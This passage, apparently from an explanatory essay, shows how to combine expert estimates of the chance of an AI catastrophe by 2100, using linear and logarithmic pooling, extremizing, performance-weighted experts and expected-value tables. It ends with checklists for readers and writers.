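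He suggests training models without the published estimates to see whether they still answer about 10%, which would be a good test. Until somebody does that, the study is evidence about what AI systems tell people, and it shouldn't change the estimate. If a reader checks the newspaper's 10% by asking a chatbot, the answer probably comes from the same surveys.

### Two averages of the same three numbers

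Suppose three experts put the chance of catastrophe at 1%, 10% and 50%. According to *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021), two methods of combining such forecasts are by far the most studied.

*Linear pooling* takes the plain mean, which is 61% divided by three, or about 20%.

*Logarithmic pooling* takes the geometric mean of the odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so the three estimates of 1%, 10% and 50% become odds of 1/99, 1/9 and 1. Multiplying them and taking the cube root gives odds of about 0.104, which is a probability of about 9%.

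The two methods respond very differently to a tiny estimate.

| The three estimates | Plain mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1%, 10%, 50% | 20.3% | 9.4% |
| 0.01%, 10%, 50% | 20.0% | 2.2% |
| 0%, 10%, 50% | 20.0% | 0% |

The plain mean is exactly right if one of the three experts knows the true probability and you have no idea which. It also keeps a single overconfident optimist from pulling the estimate close to zero. If one mechanic says a plane has a 50% chance of engine failure and another says one in a billion, the geometric mean of the odds is about one in 30,000, but few people would want to board. *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for the plain mean in general, with an example in which experts say 1% and 10%.

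The geometric mean suits experts who have seen the same evidence but interpret it differently. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) shows that it is exact when two reports repeat the same evidence. It also handles new information more consistently than the plain mean. Suppose a discovery triples everyone's odds of catastrophe. The plain mean is 34% if the three experts update before you average their estimates, but 43% if you average first and then update. The geometric mean is 24% in either order.

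Dietrich and List conclude in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* that the geometric mean can, in the right conditions, be justified as a way of getting closer to the truth, while the plain mean can be justified only as a procedure. This is a good argument for the geometric mean when everyone has studied the question carefully. It is weaker for a survey, because one respondent may type "0" to mean "very unlikely", which would make the geometric mean zero.

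Neither method automatically accounts for how much the experts' evidence overlaps, which can matter more than the choice of method. Suppose two experts both say 10%. If they rely on the same evidence, the combined estimate is 10%. But if both started at 1% and moved to 10% because of separate discoveries, each discovery multiplied the odds by 11, and someone who knew both would put the chance at 55%. If both experts had instead started at 50% and separate evidence had brought each of them down to 10%, the combined estimate would be 1.2%.

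Forecasters sometimes allow for separate evidence by *extremizing*, or pushing a combined estimate further from 50%. *Every pooling rule has its world* cites studies in which this improved scores in forecasting tournaments, and *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) explains why a small push usually helps when people hold different information. Extremizing would be risky here because the usual formula treats 50% as the starting point, and hardly anyone starts by giving extinction an even chance. Squaring the three experts' pooled odds, a strong version of the correction, would cut the estimate from 9% to about 1%.

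A writer who combines estimates should name the method and print the individual numbers, because the same three experts could support a headline of "one in five" or "one in eleven" depending on the method. The writer may also choose not to combine the estimates. *Opinion Pooling* (Elkin and Pettigrew, 2025) covers methods that use imprecise probabilities, which can represent a divided group by a range instead of a single figure.

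### Why better forecasters can't simply get more weight

Equal weights seem wasteful if some experts are better than others. The risk analyst Roger Cooke developed a method that weights experts by how well they do on a test. Each expert first estimates quantities from their own field whose true values the analyst knows or will soon learn. For each quantity, they give a middle estimate and a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time.

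The analyst then scores each expert on calibration and on how informative their ranges are. Calibration is poor if, for example, five of an expert's ten ranges miss the true value when only about one should. Informativeness matters because anyone can be right by giving enormous ranges. The analyst multiplies the two scores to get the expert's weight, and experts with very poor calibration can get no weight. Analysts have used the method for problems such as volcanic eruptions and nuclear accidents.

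The weights can change the result a lot. If the expert who said 1% got 70% of the weight, the one who said 10% got 20% and the one who said 50% got 10%, the weighted mean would be 7.7%. Swapping the first and last weights would raise it to 37.1%.

Suitable test questions are hard to find. Volcano experts can answer questions about past eruptions, but there are no past AI takeovers to ask about. Questions about next year's test scores would measure a real skill, but in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, accuracy on short-range questions had almost no connection with how worried people were about the long term. A reader couldn't apply the method anyway, because nobody has tested the six people in the newspaper story this way and surveys publish their answers anonymously.

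A speaker's past accuracy can still modestly affect the estimate. If two speakers disagree about how quickly AI will improve and only one has a good record on that subject, it makes sense to trust that speaker more about speed.

### An estimate for the story

The survey's mean for extinction or disempowerment was 18.3%, but non-response could have inflated it. Halving the weight of the four answers of 10% or more lowers the mean of the ten invented answers that imitated the 2023 results from about 16% to 11%, a reduction of about a third. The same reduction would bring 18.3% to about 12%. Most respondents were given no deadline, whereas this question ends in 2100, so it is reasonable to subtract a little more and estimate 10%.

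The panel's forecasts need a different conversion. The medians give a 3.6% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 if the chance of rapid progress is 20%, and 5.2% if it is 40%. Suppose half of these catastrophes would lead to extinction or permanent disempowerment, and there is another 2% chance that AI takes control without killing a tenth of humanity. The panel's figures then become 3.8% and 4.6%, or about 4%.

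The mean of 10% and 4% is 7%, and the geometric mean of the odds gives 6%, so the choice of method hardly matters here. Extremizing isn't justified, because the survey's respondents and the panel's experts have read many of the same arguments, and some people may belong to both groups.

Different judgements would change this estimate. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%. Adding the same 2% for a takeover without mass death would give a total of just over 2%. Taking the survey's mean at face value would give 18%.

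The estimate is therefore about 7%, and anything from 2% to 18% is defensible. The quotations, the UCL survey and the language models contributed nothing to it. It happens to be close to the hurried reader's 10%, but someone who disagrees with it can now say which step they would change. It is still mostly an average of opinions about something that has never happened, so good direct evidence about whether people can control very capable AI systems should be able to change it a lot.

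### Put a value on each outcome

If the chance of catastrophe is 7%, whether AI is likely to bring more benefit than harm still depends on how bad the catastrophe would be and how good the outcome would be in the other 93% of cases.

Suppose that AI either brings a moderate gain, worth 20 points, or causes a catastrophe. The table shows the average result for three probabilities of catastrophe and three views of how bad it would be. All the point values are invented.

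| Chance of catastrophe | Catastrophe scores −50 | Catastrophe scores −500 | Catastrophe scores −5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | +18.6 | +9.6 | −80.4 |
| 7% | +15.1 | −16.4 | −331.4 |
| 18% | +7.4 | −73.6 | −883.6 |

People who score a catastrophe at −50 get a positive average at every probability in the table, and people who score it at −5,000 always get a negative one. Choosing 2% or 18% can change the sign only for scores in between. At 7%, the average turns negative once a catastrophe is more than about 13 times as bad as the moderate gain is good. Two people can therefore argue about the probability when they actually disagree about how bad a catastrophe would be.

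AI researchers have no special authority over that value, because choosing it is a moral judgement. Coady denies that there can be moral experts. Alexandra objects that Coady's argument would also rule out experts in history, but also points out that when someone makes a hard moral choice on a wiser person's advice, we hold the chooser responsible, not the adviser. You are likewise responsible for the value you choose, even if you reasonably rely on a researcher for the probability.

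Someone who thinks AI is good on balance could also prefer to delay it, because a delay can raise an average that is already positive. Suppose a good outcome scores +20 and a catastrophe scores −200. At a 7% risk of catastrophe, the average is +4.6. If a delay reduced the gain to 18 points and the risk to 6%, the average would rise to +4.9. Bengio and colleagues write that governments may lock in ineffective measures if they act too early, but may leave society exposed if they wait for conclusive data.

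### A checklist for readers

- Write down the event, the deadline and the conditions before you look at any numbers.
- Ask what prompted the story, and whom the reporter would have called if something else had happened that week.
- Count the separate routes by which the speakers reached their opinion, not the number of speakers.
- Give extra weight to anyone you would have expected to say the opposite.
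- Check whether each percentage is a probability or a share of people.
- Decide how bad the worst outcome would be separately from how likely it is.

### A checklist for writers

- State how you chose the speakers. For example: "We contacted eleven researchers after the resignation. Six replied, and three of them had worked together."
- Mention any employer, teacher or campaign that the speakers share.
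- Give a denominator, such as the size of the team that two critics belong to, or the number of people a survey invited.
- Quote the survey question, including its deadline or the lack of one.
- Report the spread of answers as well as the middle one.
- If you combine estimates, name the method and print the numbers that went into it.
- Don't present a chatbot's estimate as another expert opinion.
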